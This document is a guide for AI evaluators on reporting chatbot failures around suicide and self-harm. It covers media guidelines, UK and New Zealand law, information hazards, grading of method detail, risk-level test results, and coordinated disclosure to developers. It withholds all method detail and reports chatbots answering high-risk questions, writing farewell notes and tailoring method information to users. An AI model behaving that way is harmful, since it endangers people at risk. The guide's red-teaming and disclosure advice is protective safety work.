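WHO advises against putting suicide-related content at the top of the news, which conflicts with the need to tell users when a widely used chatbot gives dangerous answers. It even discourages flooding a community with well-meant prevention stories. But the evidence for this advice comes mostly from repeated, high-profile coverage of deaths, and the evidence on general stories about suicide is too weak to justify keeping a safety warning quiet. The British press regulator doesn't enforce the advice on prominence. According to HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for journalists, the regulator made clear when it circulated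 an earlier version of the Samaritans guidelines that individual editors decide how prominent a story should be.

A reasonable compromise is to publicize the product's fault and give suicide itself less emphasis. The headline "Chatbot's crisis banner fails in most tests" is a warning people can act on, and it contains neither a method nor the word "suicide". Evaluators can also write directly to schools, clinicians and regulators without relying on front-page coverage.

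The advice on headlines causes a smaller problem for academic papers. A paper without the word "suicide" in its title would be harder to find in a database, so other researchers might miss the result. Samaritans' version of the rule works better here. The word can stay in the paper's title, which few people outside research will see, and be left out of a press release.

Naming the chatbot would also go against earlier Samaritans advice, reported by HoldtheFrontPage, that journalists should avoid naming specific websites or online games linked to self-harm. But if evaluators didn't say which chatbot had failed, the company would be under little pressure to fix it. Samaritans was responding to scares about online challenges, and said there was no officially confirmed evidence linking them to suicide or self-harm. A test result is evidence, and naming ChatGPT won't lead readers to a service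 they hadn't heard of. The advice makes more sense for a small app that people might seek out because it has no safeguards. In that case, evaluators should tell the developer and the regulator first, and it may be better to leave the name out of the public version until the fault is fixed.

The rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause suits the evidence well, but companies could misuse it. News coverage shows why evaluators need the rule. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases in which a chatbot user had come to psychiatric harm, most often suicide. Of the 61 articles with complete coding, 45 mainly attributed the harm to the AI system's behaviour. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34, and only one relied on police or medical documents.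 Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote but rarely what else was happening in the person's life.

Reporters used the word "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles. A red-teaming paper that cites one of these cases should keep that word, because a failed test shows what a chatbot can write, not why a particular person died.

WHO accepts that one factor may have been significant in a suicide and objects only to presenting it as the whole explanation. A company would be misreading this rule if it quoted it to argue that its product played no part. If the record shows that a chatbot supplied information about a method to someone who later died, an evaluator can report that and add that suicide has many causes.

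### Whether guidelines change what gets published

Translating the rules is worth the effort only if people follow them and some benefit results. The best evidence is a February 2026 meta-analysis by Scotti Requena and colleagues. It covers 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after a guideline came out. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting and three measured suicides, with two measuring both. The researchers matched each country's rules to the WHO's 14 recommendations and covered all but the one on journalists' own wellbeing, which no study had measured.

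They express the change in reporting as a risk ratio, which is the share of articles that followed a rule after the guideline divided by the share that followed it before. A ratio above 1 means better compliance. For the rule against describing the method, the ratio was 1.33 (12 studies, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53). If 45 of every 100 articles had left out the method before the guideline, about 60 would have left it out afterwards and about 40 would still have described it.

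Compliance with the advice to explain the facts about suicide also improved (1.56, 1.30 to 1.88). Compliance with the single-cause rule improved less (1.16, 1.02 to 1.33), and this result is fragile. The interval only just excludes no change, and with 13 rules tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. A statistical check also suggested that small studies might have inflated the estimate.

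Reporting of suicide notes did not improve. The ratio of compliance afterwards to compliance before was 0.96 (six studies, 0.93 to 1.00), which could still mean a substantial rise in violations. Most suicide stories probably don't quote a note, so compliance may have been high from the start. If 95 of every 100 articles had complied before, a ratio of 0.96 would mean that 91 did afterwards, and the number breaking the rule would have risen from 5 to 9. Compliance on prominence did not improve either (0.98), so an evaluator shouldn't count on newspapers to give a story little prominence.

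The researchers compared the yearly suicide rate after the guideline with the rate before. The pooled ratio was 0.97, or 3% fewer suicides, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a 16% fall, an 11% rise or no effect. The estimate comes from only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, and their results differed greatly. The Austrian study compared 17 years with the following 18, and much besides newspaper reporting must have changed over that time. The follow-up in the later Canadian study ran from 2019 to 2021 and so included the pandemic.

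A national suicide rate is a poor measure of a guideline's effect, because better reporting can prevent only the deaths that bad reporting would have caused, and those are a small part of the total. The guidelines could be saving lives even if none of these studies could detect it.

In a more dramatic example from WHO, researchers persuaded newspapers in Vienna to report suicides by one method with more restraint. Suicides by that method then fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. The first fall could explain all of the second only if more than a quarter of the city's suicides had been by that method, which WHO doesn't claim. Something else probably contributed to the overall fall.

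The figures on reporting quality are more convincing, but they also have limits. None of the studies had a comparison group, so newspapers might have improved anyway as attitudes to mental illness changed. Coders also had to judge whether an article "educates the public", among other things, and no study used a standard rating scale. The field is also small. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, was a lead author of the 2023 WHO guide, and he and his co-authors wrote several of the studies they pooled. They report unflattering results plainly, and the overlap isn't a reason to dismiss their findings.

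Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm. The data on suicides are too imprecise to establish this, but it is hard to see how leaving the suicide method out of a report would lead to more deaths. They also suspect that guidelines work better where journalists helped to write them and received training, as in Australia, but they could not test this because many studies did not describe how the guidelines were promoted.

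All 14 studies of reporting quality examined news coverage, so we don't know whether researchers would follow such rules. If the suspicion about training is right, an evaluation team should agree on the rules before testing begins and check each draft against them. Software might help with the checking. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) describes an AI tool that rates articles against the WHO guidelines and rewrites them. On 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the tool was built for news stories and might not check for method detail in a spreadsheet of prompts.

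### Which rules are binding

The WHO and Samaritans guidelines are voluntary, and Samaritans describes its own as advisory. Some publishers must also follow stricter rules, which in the UK come mostly from a press code and a broadcasting code.

The Editors' Code (2026) applies to newspapers and magazines that have signed a contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Under Clause 5, "care should be taken to avoid excessive detail of the method used", subject to the media's right to report legal proceedings. The Editors' Codebook extends the clause to attempted suicide and to any article that makes a method seem quick, easy or painless. The clause would therefore probably cover a newspaper that printed a chatbot's description of a method, even if the user was invented.

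IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* explains how the regulator decides what is excessive. Editors should ask whether a detail is necessary to explain the events, and be ready to justify including it. IPSO concedes that research can't quantify the risk from any single detail, so the decision is a matter of judgement.

In 2018, IPSO, a UK press regulator, ruled on complaints about two local newspapers that had covered the same inquest and named an unusual substance. One had also reported the amount, what the person had mixed it with and how much would be lethal. IPSO upheld the complaint against that newspaper because a reader could have used the article to copy the act. It rejected the complaint against the other, which had not explained how much was needed or how to obtain or take the substance. WHO's advice is stricter, and the evidence on little-known methods supports more caution, because the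 name alone may be what a reader lacks. An evaluator who named such a substance would therefore publish too much, even without the details that led IPSO to uphold the first complaint.

The Editors' Code allows exceptions in the public interest, which includes protecting public health and exposing an organisation's failure to meet its obligations. A report on a dangerous chatbot could qualify. But the editor must show that the detail was proportionate and explain how they reached the decision at the time. Evaluators could usefully record the same reasoning for every detail they retain.

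The code covers an opinion article that an evaluator writes for a member newspaper, because publishers must apply it to outside contributors, including non-journalists. It covers a research paper in an academic journal or on a laboratory's website only if the publisher has a contract with IPSO.

Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), the harm and offence section of the UK communications regulator's Broadcasting Code, contains a rule for broadcasters that suits chatbot tests better. Under rule 2.5, "Methods of suicide and self-harm must not be included in programmes" unless both editorial reasons and the context justify it. Context includes the time of broadcast, the likely audience and the effect on people who come across the material unawares. The rule covers self-harm as well as suicide and doesn't require a death, so it plainly applies to a presenter reading out a harmful response. It binds the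 broadcaster and doesn't apply to the paper under discussion, but an evaluator who brings an unredacted transcript to a television interview may be giving the producer material that can't be shown.

Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act requires the companies that run websites and apps to protect users from illegal and harmful material. These duties are not aimed at a paper's author, but a platform might remove a transcript that contains method detail, whatever the reason for posting it.

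In New Zealand, section 71 of the *Coroners Act 2006* prohibits people from making public the method or suspected method of a suicide, or any detail that suggests it, such as the place of death, according to the Ministry of Justice. The restrictions cover the media and the general public, including researchers. *Safely reporting about suicide*, a guide for media and digital creators, adds that nobody may describe a death as a suicide before the coroner has found that it was, although "suspected suicide" is allowed. The chief coroner can grant exemptions.

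Section 71 concerns real deaths, so a paper about invented users would not break it, however much detail it gave about methods. A paper could break it by also describing the method used in a real New Zealand case. It is less clear whether the section applies when the author or the death is abroad. An earlier version, which Steven Price quotes on his media law blog, covered only deaths that occurred in New Zealand.

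New Zealand's legal restrictions on reporting suicide used to be broader. Beck (2026), in a law thesis on section 71, traces them to 1951. By 2014, the Ministry of Justice was reporting complaints that they were unclear, too restrictive and neither obeyed nor enforced. According to Scoop's *Revised Restrictions for Suicide Reporting Recommended*, the Law Commission concluded that broad limits were an unjustified restriction on free expression, though it accepted that descriptions of the method could affect vulnerable people. Parliament narrowed the law in 2016 but kept the ban on publishing the method. An evaluator who wants to include the method from a New Zealand death should first ask the chief coroner for an exemption.

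## Deciding which details the finding needs

WHO and Samaritans wrote their rules for news stories, but a chatbot test produces prompts, personas, ratings and often thousands of responses. An evaluator should decide what to do with this material before drafting, because a striking response is hard to cut once the argument depends on it.

### Start from the claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write each claim in one sentence, including its count.
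2. Under each claim, list the least evidence that would convince a sceptical reader.
3. Grade the remaining material by what it would add for a person at risk.
4. Sort that material into four groups: publish, paraphrase, share under conditions, or destroy.

The ChatGPT Health test shows how little detail readers need to assess some claims. To accept that the crisis banner appeared for 4 of 14 patient descriptions, they need the counts, the rule for counting a banner, the product version and the date. To judge whether the banner was less reliable for patients with a method in mind, they also need to know which descriptions mentioned a method, but not which method. The paper also printed the 27-year-old patient's line, which readers don't need to assess either claim.

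Sometimes the list of evidence contains method detail, usually because the claim is too ambitious. If the claim is "The chatbot gave accurate instructions," readers may want to check the instructions. A claim such as "Two clinicians judged that the response could help someone act on suicidal thoughts" can be supported with the clinicians' ratings, which are safe to print. If no rewording works, the claim has to be left out of the public version.

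The nonprofit evaluator Transluce reported its findings in about the right amount of detail in August 2026. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. Most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and other suicide-related tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Models also increasingly suggested seeking support in the same response that supplied the harmful material. Developers can act on both findings, and readers can understand them without seeing a farewell note.

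Counts, scoring criteria and prompts without method detail usually belong in the "publish" group. An evaluator should paraphrase material when the claim depends on the kind of material but not its wording. The developer may need full responses to find the fault, and a reviewer may need them to check the ratings, so the evaluator shares those under conditions. The evaluator should eventually delete everything else, such as surplus responses from trying out prompts, because stored files can leak, but only after the paper is out and any dispute about it is over. If a lawsuit seems possible, the evaluator should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

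The closest published scheme is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. It sorts the results of biology tests into three tiers. The public gets the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts also get detailed methods. Only those who can act on an exploitable weakness learn its specifics, at least until the developer fixes it or a set period passes, such as 12 months. The tier can depend on the result, since describing a test may be harmless if the model passed but risky if it failed.

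Evaluators of self-harm responses should be stricter than the Forum about printing example tasks, because a person at risk may be able to act on a single sentence, while misusing biology generally takes skill and equipment. Evaluators have less reason to copy the Forum's caution about disclosing weaknesses, because its members make the models under test and benefit when failures stay private. The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its chatbot safe should publish more about its tests than one that admits a problem.

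### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of information hazard by how the information is passed on. These distinctions explain why removing the instructions from a response may not be enough.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint or the amounts and steps in a chatbot's response. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, for example from the name of a little-known method.

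An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person intent on harm has countless options to search through, and a document that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. A list of the questions that a chatbot answers most readily could do the same.

Two other hazards come from how a finding is presented. A template hazard arises when a paper gives readers something to imitate, such as a farewell note or a persona with a detailed life story. An evocation hazard comes from vivid wording, which can trigger states of mind that dry prose would not. For example, quoting a chatbot's warm, personal message telling a user that death makes sense is riskier than reporting that the response encouraged suicide.

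Bostrom's "temptation hazard" fits self-harm better than his many examples of an enemy who wants to hurt someone else. People sometimes resist an impulse by putting something out of their minds, and information about it can undermine that effort. A reader trying not to act on suicidal thoughts is in this position, and may have come across the information without looking for it.

Deciding whether to publish an information hazard requires weighing its possible harms against its benefits, which Bostrom explicitly did not do when he catalogued the harms. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because secrecy makes an idea look valuable. Blacking out one word in a nearly complete response may make that word look valuable, so paraphrasing the response is often safer.

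### Grading the remaining material

Five properties determine most of what a passage would add for a person at risk.

| Property | Adds little | Adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Says only that a response discussed methods | Gives a name, an amount, a place or steps |
| Personal tailoring | Applies to nobody in particular | Fits the age, home or circumstances of a particular person |
| Novelty | Most adults already know it | The clinicians rating it had to look it up |
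| Ease of acting on it | Requires access or skills that few people have | Requires nothing the reader doesn't already have |
| Organization | Mentions scattered facts | Ranks options or puts steps in order |

A single high grade should keep a passage out of the paper. If the evaluator averaged the grades, a passage that named an obscure method could pass because it gave no instructions. Two people, at least one with clinical experience, should grade each passage separately, and the stricter grade should apply.

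They should also grade combinations of details. A persona's age, a type of place and a paraphrased request may each look harmless, but a reader may work out the missing method from all three. Likewise, a transcript of increasingly specific questions should get a higher grade than its worst single message. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, Ryan McBain of RAND argued that a chatbot should respond differently to such a run of questions than to any one of them alone.

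### Reporting failures by risk level

In a 2025 study, McBain and his colleagues asked each of three chatbots the same 30 questions 100 times and reported the results by the questions' risk level. Petrova's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (2025) describes how they set the levels. Thirteen mental health clinicians, including psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The average rating determined the question's level, from very low to very high. Two of the researchers then coded whether each response was direct.

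Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, later put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models, again 100 times each, and used an AI model to judge the responses. The table combines both studies' results for three of the five levels, showing the percentage of responses that answered directly.

| Risk level | Questions | ChatGPT, 2024 | Claude, 2024 | Gemini, 2024 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
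|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| High | 5 | 78 | 69 | 20 | 34 | 79 | 56 |
| Very high | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.2 |

This table shows how serious the failures were and how often they happened, without including anything people could use to hurt themselves. In 2024, all three chatbots refused all of the most dangerous questions, but ChatGPT and Claude answered most of those one level below. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT answered 73% of low-risk questions, a slightly lower rate than for high-risk ones. Gemini mostly avoided the subject, including harmless questions about statistics.

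The number of questions matters as much as the percentages. ChatGPT's 78% comes from 500 responses to only five questions. Repetition shows how consistently a chatbot answers those five, but gives little evidence of how it would answer others. Gemini would score exactly 25% if it answered one question every time and three others never. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and judged McBain's the most methodologically robust evidence so far on how chatbots assess risk. It repeats McBain's conclusion that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the middle risk levels. That conclusion was based on finding that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk ones. With so few questions at most levels, McBain's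 study could easily have missed a real difference.

An average can also hide one bad failure. GPT-5.1's 14% at the highest level comes almost entirely from a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues reported this without printing the question. Readers learn that the model had one serious gap rather than a general tendency to answer, and the developer can ask which question it was. Other evaluators can do the same by numbering their questions and giving a count for each, provided the public can't match the numbers of dangerous questions to their wording.

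The harmless questions belong in the table too. *Beyond Simulations*, four of whose six authors work for Slingshot AI, compared the company's mental health chatbot, Ash, with the OpenAI models. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but it also answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk ones. A table that showed only the dangerous levels would make such a chatbot look better at judging risk than it is.

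McBain's study had other limits. The results describe models from late 2024, the clinicians were a small convenience sample, each test was a single message, and some refusals may have been reactions to a keyword. Petrova also reports that ChatGPT consistently referred people to an outdated hotline number instead of 988, a failure that evaluators can publish in full.

### Whether the questions were safe to print

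McBain and his colleagues made their questions available, which allowed Stamatis and colleagues to reuse them. It also allowed several news stories to reprint questions that name methods. HealthDay reported the main results without naming any methods.

The risk levels don't show which questions are safe to print, because the clinicians rated the danger of answering them. One medium-risk question came from someone who had suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, and printing it would hurt nobody. Some high-risk questions name methods or ask how they compare. They contain no instructions, but they can bring a method to mind or suggest a comparison the reader hadn't considered. Readers can also put these questions to a chatbot, and the published percentages show how often chatbots answered. The 2024 models are out of date, but GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions about as often as the old ChatGPT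 had.

Printing the questions probably did much less harm than printing the responses would have. Still, the researchers could have published a safer version with little loss. They could have printed every question that contained no method detail, added one redacted example from each higher level, and given the full set to other researchers on request. The Frontier Model Forum recommends something similar for biology tests, which is to publish one example question with the hazardous part removed. Stamatis and colleagues would have had to ask for the questions, which might have delayed their comparison but would not have prevented it.

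### "It is already on the internet"

The usual argument for printing a response is that the chatbot learned it from public web pages, so readers could have found it anyway. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses a careful version of this argument, reasoning that describing its attack technique and instruction templates gives attackers little extra help because both were already public. The authors don't release the full set of harmful responses, but offer it on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams.

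They were right to treat attack techniques and chatbot responses differently. Describing an already published attack technique in another paper adds little. A chatbot's response may be new even if every fact in it is old, because the model can collect facts from many pages, rank them and fit them to one user. Clinicians quoted in *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* said that patients who researched methods online mostly wanted information that would let them compare methods. All of the clinicians regarded this research as a risk behaviour, and a ranked response saves the reader the work of comparing.

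There is some evidence that people act on what they find online. *Online harms?*, a study of young people in the UK who died by suicide, identified 68 who had searched the internet for information about methods. The records showed which method 33 of them had looked up, and 21 of those 33 died by a method they had searched for. Some had probably chosen the method before searching, so we can't conclude from these figures that the information caused any deaths. But the study does show that people close to suicide use public information, so its availability is a poor reason to reprint it.

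Reprinting also reaches new readers, which creates the attention hazard that Bostrom described. WHO advises keeping suicide notes out of the news for the same reason, even when they are already public. An evaluation may also add expert ratings that the web page lacked. If clinicians rate a printed response as accurate and highly dangerous, a person looking for a method may take the rating as a recommendation.

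If the information is easy to find, the paper doesn't need to reprint it. The evaluator can write that two raters found the same information on public websites, without naming the sites. Public availability is a stronger reason to include general facts about chatbots, such as that some will write a farewell note. Axios reported this to a large audience, so repeating it tells readers almost nothing new.

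### How much openness a finding needs

The better case for publishing is accountability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing test results builds public trust by giving evidence for safety claims, and lets outsiders scrutinise the methods. Developers already share details with some outside organisations, but the paper argues that a wider pool of reviewers would help because the field is young and testing before release is sometimes rushed. Secrecy can also protect a company, because if only the developer and the evaluator have seen the responses, the developer can call them unrepresentative and the public can't tell who is right.

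Most of these benefits come from describing the test openly. Readers can find a biased choice of prompts or a careless scoring rule without seeing a dangerous response, so evaluators who withhold responses should publish more than usual about how they chose prompts and scored results. A description of the method won't help a reader who suspects that the raters misjudged the responses. Evaluators can settle that doubt by having a qualified outsider read the originals under agreed conditions. Printing one vivid response wouldn't settle it, because readers wouldn't know whether the response was typical.

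Printing method detail has a small benefit that can be gained in other ways, and it could lead to a death that nobody will be able to trace to the paper. Evaluators should leave method detail out by default, and anyone who wants to include a detail should have to show which claim would fail without it.

### An invented report

Suppose a team tests Chatbot X in five scenarios, with 200 simulated conversations in each. The capitalised terms are placeholders for real details in the team's private notes.

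| Finding | What the team does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot X gave no helpline in 62 of 200 conversations with users who mentioned suicidal thoughts. | **Publish** the count, scoring rule and prompts. | The prompts describe distress but contain no method. |
| 2. Chatbot X ranked METHODS A TO D in 38 of 200 conversations. | **Publish** the count and risk level. **Paraphrase** the prompt as a request to compare methods. **Share** the responses with the developer. | The methods are well known, but the ranking organises them for the reader. |
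| 3. Chatbot X wrote a farewell note in 121 of 200 conversations in which the user had earlier mentioned suicidal thoughts. | **Publish** the count and how often the chatbot offered help first. **Paraphrase** the request. **Share** ten notes with the developer and later **destroy** the other 111. | A reader could copy a note, and ten are enough to show the developer the fault. |
| 4. Chatbot X adapted METHOD A to a user's access to PLACE B in 17 of 200 long conversations. | **Publish** the count and the number of messages before the failure. **Paraphrase** the response as "adapted method information to the user's circumstances". **Share** the transcripts with the developer and a reviewer. | A reader in similar circumstances could use the same advice. |
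| 5. Chatbot X named METHOD E, which the team's clinicians had never heard of, in 3 of 200 conversations. | **Share** the transcripts with the developer. **Publish** nothing specific. | The name alone could be enough for someone to act on. |

The fourth finding needs more care than the second, although it happened less than half as often. If the team removed only METHOD A from the transcript, a reader could probably guess the rest from the user's circumstances and the chatbot's advice about them. The team therefore also has to replace the persona with a description such as "an adult who had mentioned where they lived".

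The fifth finding is the most dangerous, though it has the lowest failure rate. The team can't print METHOD E, and naming the type of method would narrow a reader's search. Publishing the prompt would let people get the name from Chatbot X, or perhaps from another chatbot after the developer fixes this one. A person at risk would learn even from the sentence "Chatbot X revealed a little-known method" that such a method exists and where to ask about it.

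The team can still include the failure in its total. Three of the scenarios asked for method information, and Chatbot X gave it in 58 of those 600 conversations. A reader could subtract the 38 and 17 failures in the second and fourth findings from 58 and learn that the chatbot failed three times in another scenario. That is harmless as long as the paper doesn't describe the scenario.

With this solution, the public won't learn about the most serious failure, and the company will face less pressure to fix it than it would after a headline. The team should accept these drawbacks because nobody outside the company could use the name to make Chatbot X safer, and people at risk could use it to hurt themselves. The name would still be unsafe to publish after a fix, since METHOD E would be just as dangerous.

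## Telling the developer before publication

In the invented test of Chatbot X, the team kept its most dangerous findings out of the paper and saved them for the developer. The team still has to decide whom to contact, what to send, and how long to wait before publishing the rest. Software security researchers have faced the same questions for about three decades, and they usually use coordinated disclosure.

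### How software security does it

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them. It describes the process in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder sends the company a private report. The company acknowledges it, checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, and develops a fix. Both sides keep the details private under an embargo until an agreed date, after which the finder publishes.

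Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the company. It shortens the wait for especially serious flaws and lengthens it when a fix requires a fundamental change, such as a new technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows more time. Its *90+30 policy* gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company does so, the team waits until 30 days after the fix to publish the flaw, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90, though a company that will have a fix ready within another 14 days can ask for a grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the company has 7 days instead of 90.

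The deadline is meant to make companies hurry. Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) says its researchers spent more than a decade letting companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, while attackers regularly found the same flaws on their own. With deadlines, companies fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline. That figure has no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. A small evaluator without Google's name can expect slower responses.

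Project Zero also defends publishing unfixed flaws, arguing that attackers would need to do a lot more work to turn one of its reports into a usable attack. That defence fails for details of self-harm methods, which a reader may be able to use without further work, even after the developer has fixed the chatbot. In self-harm work, the deadline should therefore decide when the finding is published, but method details should stay out of the public version whatever the developer does.

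### Where the model fails for chatbots

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but retraining a chatbot, adding filters or rewriting its standing instructions can make harmful output rarer without ending it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. Google rejected reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, partly because a complete fix "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". An evaluator and a developer therefore need to agree on what counts as fixed, such as a failure rate below a stated level on a stated set of prompts.

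Random variation in the chatbot's responses makes this harder. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta excludes problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently. OpenAI (2026) asks for a success rate of at least 50% in reports of attacks that use hidden text to hijack an AI agent. OpenAI doesn't apply that threshold to self-harm. If a company did, only one of the five findings about Chatbot X would meet it, namely that the chatbot wrote farewell notes in 121 of 200 conversations.

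Randomness also affects retests of a fix. Chatbot X named METHOD E in 3 of 200 conversations. If the developer changed nothing and the true failure rate was 1.5%, a second run of 200 would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures (0.985 to the power of 200). The true rate could easily be lower, and at 0.5% that chance rises to 37%. At the same 0.5% rate, a run of 1,000 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of producing no failures, so rare failures need a much larger retest than common ones.

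Models from different companies often share a weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so evaluators have to notify each company themselves, as Northeastern University researchers did when they wrote to four. An embargo is more likely to fail as more parties join, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests a shorter one when there are many. The simplest arrangement is to write to every company on the same day with the same deadline, and to send each one only the transcripts from its own product.

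A software embargo protects users because attackers can't exploit a flaw they haven't heard of. The biggest difference with self-harm is that a chatbot can fail a distressed person during the wait with no attacker involved. Another reason Google's policy gives for rejecting jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense for attacks by one customer on another, but it overlooks self-harm, where the person in the session is the one in danger. A failure that reached one in a thousand of the ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would affect more than a thousand people a week, based on OpenAI's estimate of how many such users there are.

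The embargo also protects less than it does in software, because a paper without method detail or working prompts gives readers little to misuse. Both points favour a shorter wait than Project Zero's. CERT/CC's 45 days is a reasonable starting point for a failure that ordinary users could meet, though that is a judgement, not a research finding. Notifying the developer first is still worthwhile because the developer can start on a fix, point out errors such as a wrong version number, and receive evidence withheld from the public.

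### What a flaw report contains

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposed adapting these routines to AI. It recommended standard report templates, rules of conduct for testers, legal protection for those who follow the rules, and coordination centres that would forward each report to everyone affected. For example, a company could subscribe to reports tagged with its model's name, and a government agency to those tagged with a type of harm. The idea of tags came from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published earlier that year.

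Shayne Longpre, that paper's lead author, later helped build a working version. FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, is a free online form that produces one standard report and can send it to many recipients. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

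FLARE-AI's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A self-harm failure found in testing, with no known victim and no attacker, would count as a hazard. If a real user had been hurt, it would count as an incident.

The report must include an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Evaluators should also fill in most of the optional fields, which cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files, who is affected, and any plans to publish. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the exact model and version, the way the tester reached it (website, app or programming interface), and the location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients also consider publication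 plans critical for setting priorities, yet only two existing forms include them.

FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose who receives a report, including dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and AI incident databases, some of which are public. This is convenient, but risky for self-harm findings, because a description written for the developer's engineers could end up in a public database. FLARE-AI blocks reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper authorities, but Longpre and colleagues describe no such safeguard for suicide methods.

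Child-safety experts consulted for FLARE-AI recommended sending detailed evidence only to the authorities and a separate, sanitised report to FLARE-AI. An evaluator can likewise send every recipient a report without method detail and give the transcripts only to the developer. The first message should ask for a secure way to send the transcripts and warn that they concern suicide, so that the employee sorting the inbox doesn't open a farewell note unprepared.

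FLARE-AI is too new for anyone to know whether it speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues list its effect on reporting rates and response times as a question for future research. FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators, so evaluators have to contact regulators separately.

### A test of OpenAI's consumer form

Many evaluators will first come across the reporting form meant for ordinary users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's form in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how CCDH researchers created a ChatGPT account for a simulated 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations on 16 September 2025, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses, each on a separate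 form.

Two weeks later, OpenAI had replied once, on 24 September. The reply didn't identify the report it was answering, address the harmful output or offer a next step.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can't rely on the consumer form for coordinated disclosure, which requires an acknowledgement and someone to negotiate with. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats such reports in general, because all 20 came from one account and two conversations, and staff or software may have handled them as a single case. CCDH counted replies but didn't report whether anyone had read the forms or whether ChatGPT's behaviour later changed.

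The test also can't show how OpenAI responds to researchers, because researchers have a different channel. Longpre and colleagues list OpenAI's content form separately from its form on Bugcrowd, a company that sorts and coordinates flaw reports for its clients. Only the Bugcrowd form had a process for sharing reports with others and a route to publication.

### Channels for researchers

Many researcher channels exclude harmful output. Piao and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output accepted reports of it, and 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. As of August 2025, 36% of the 264 companies in their sample had no public channel. The sample came from product lists that businesses use when buying software, so it provides little evidence about the small companion apps that lonely or distressed people may use.

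The table shows the most relevant routes at four large developers. The entries for Google and Meta come from the two surveys and may have changed since.

| Company | Route for a self-harm finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 | OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, and decides case by case on flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix |
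| Anthropic | Email addresses for safety issues and jailbreaks | Anthropic asks bounty participants to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they can publish |
| Google | Separate channels for abuse risks and for content violations | The main AI bounty excludes content violations |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Meta excludes problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently |

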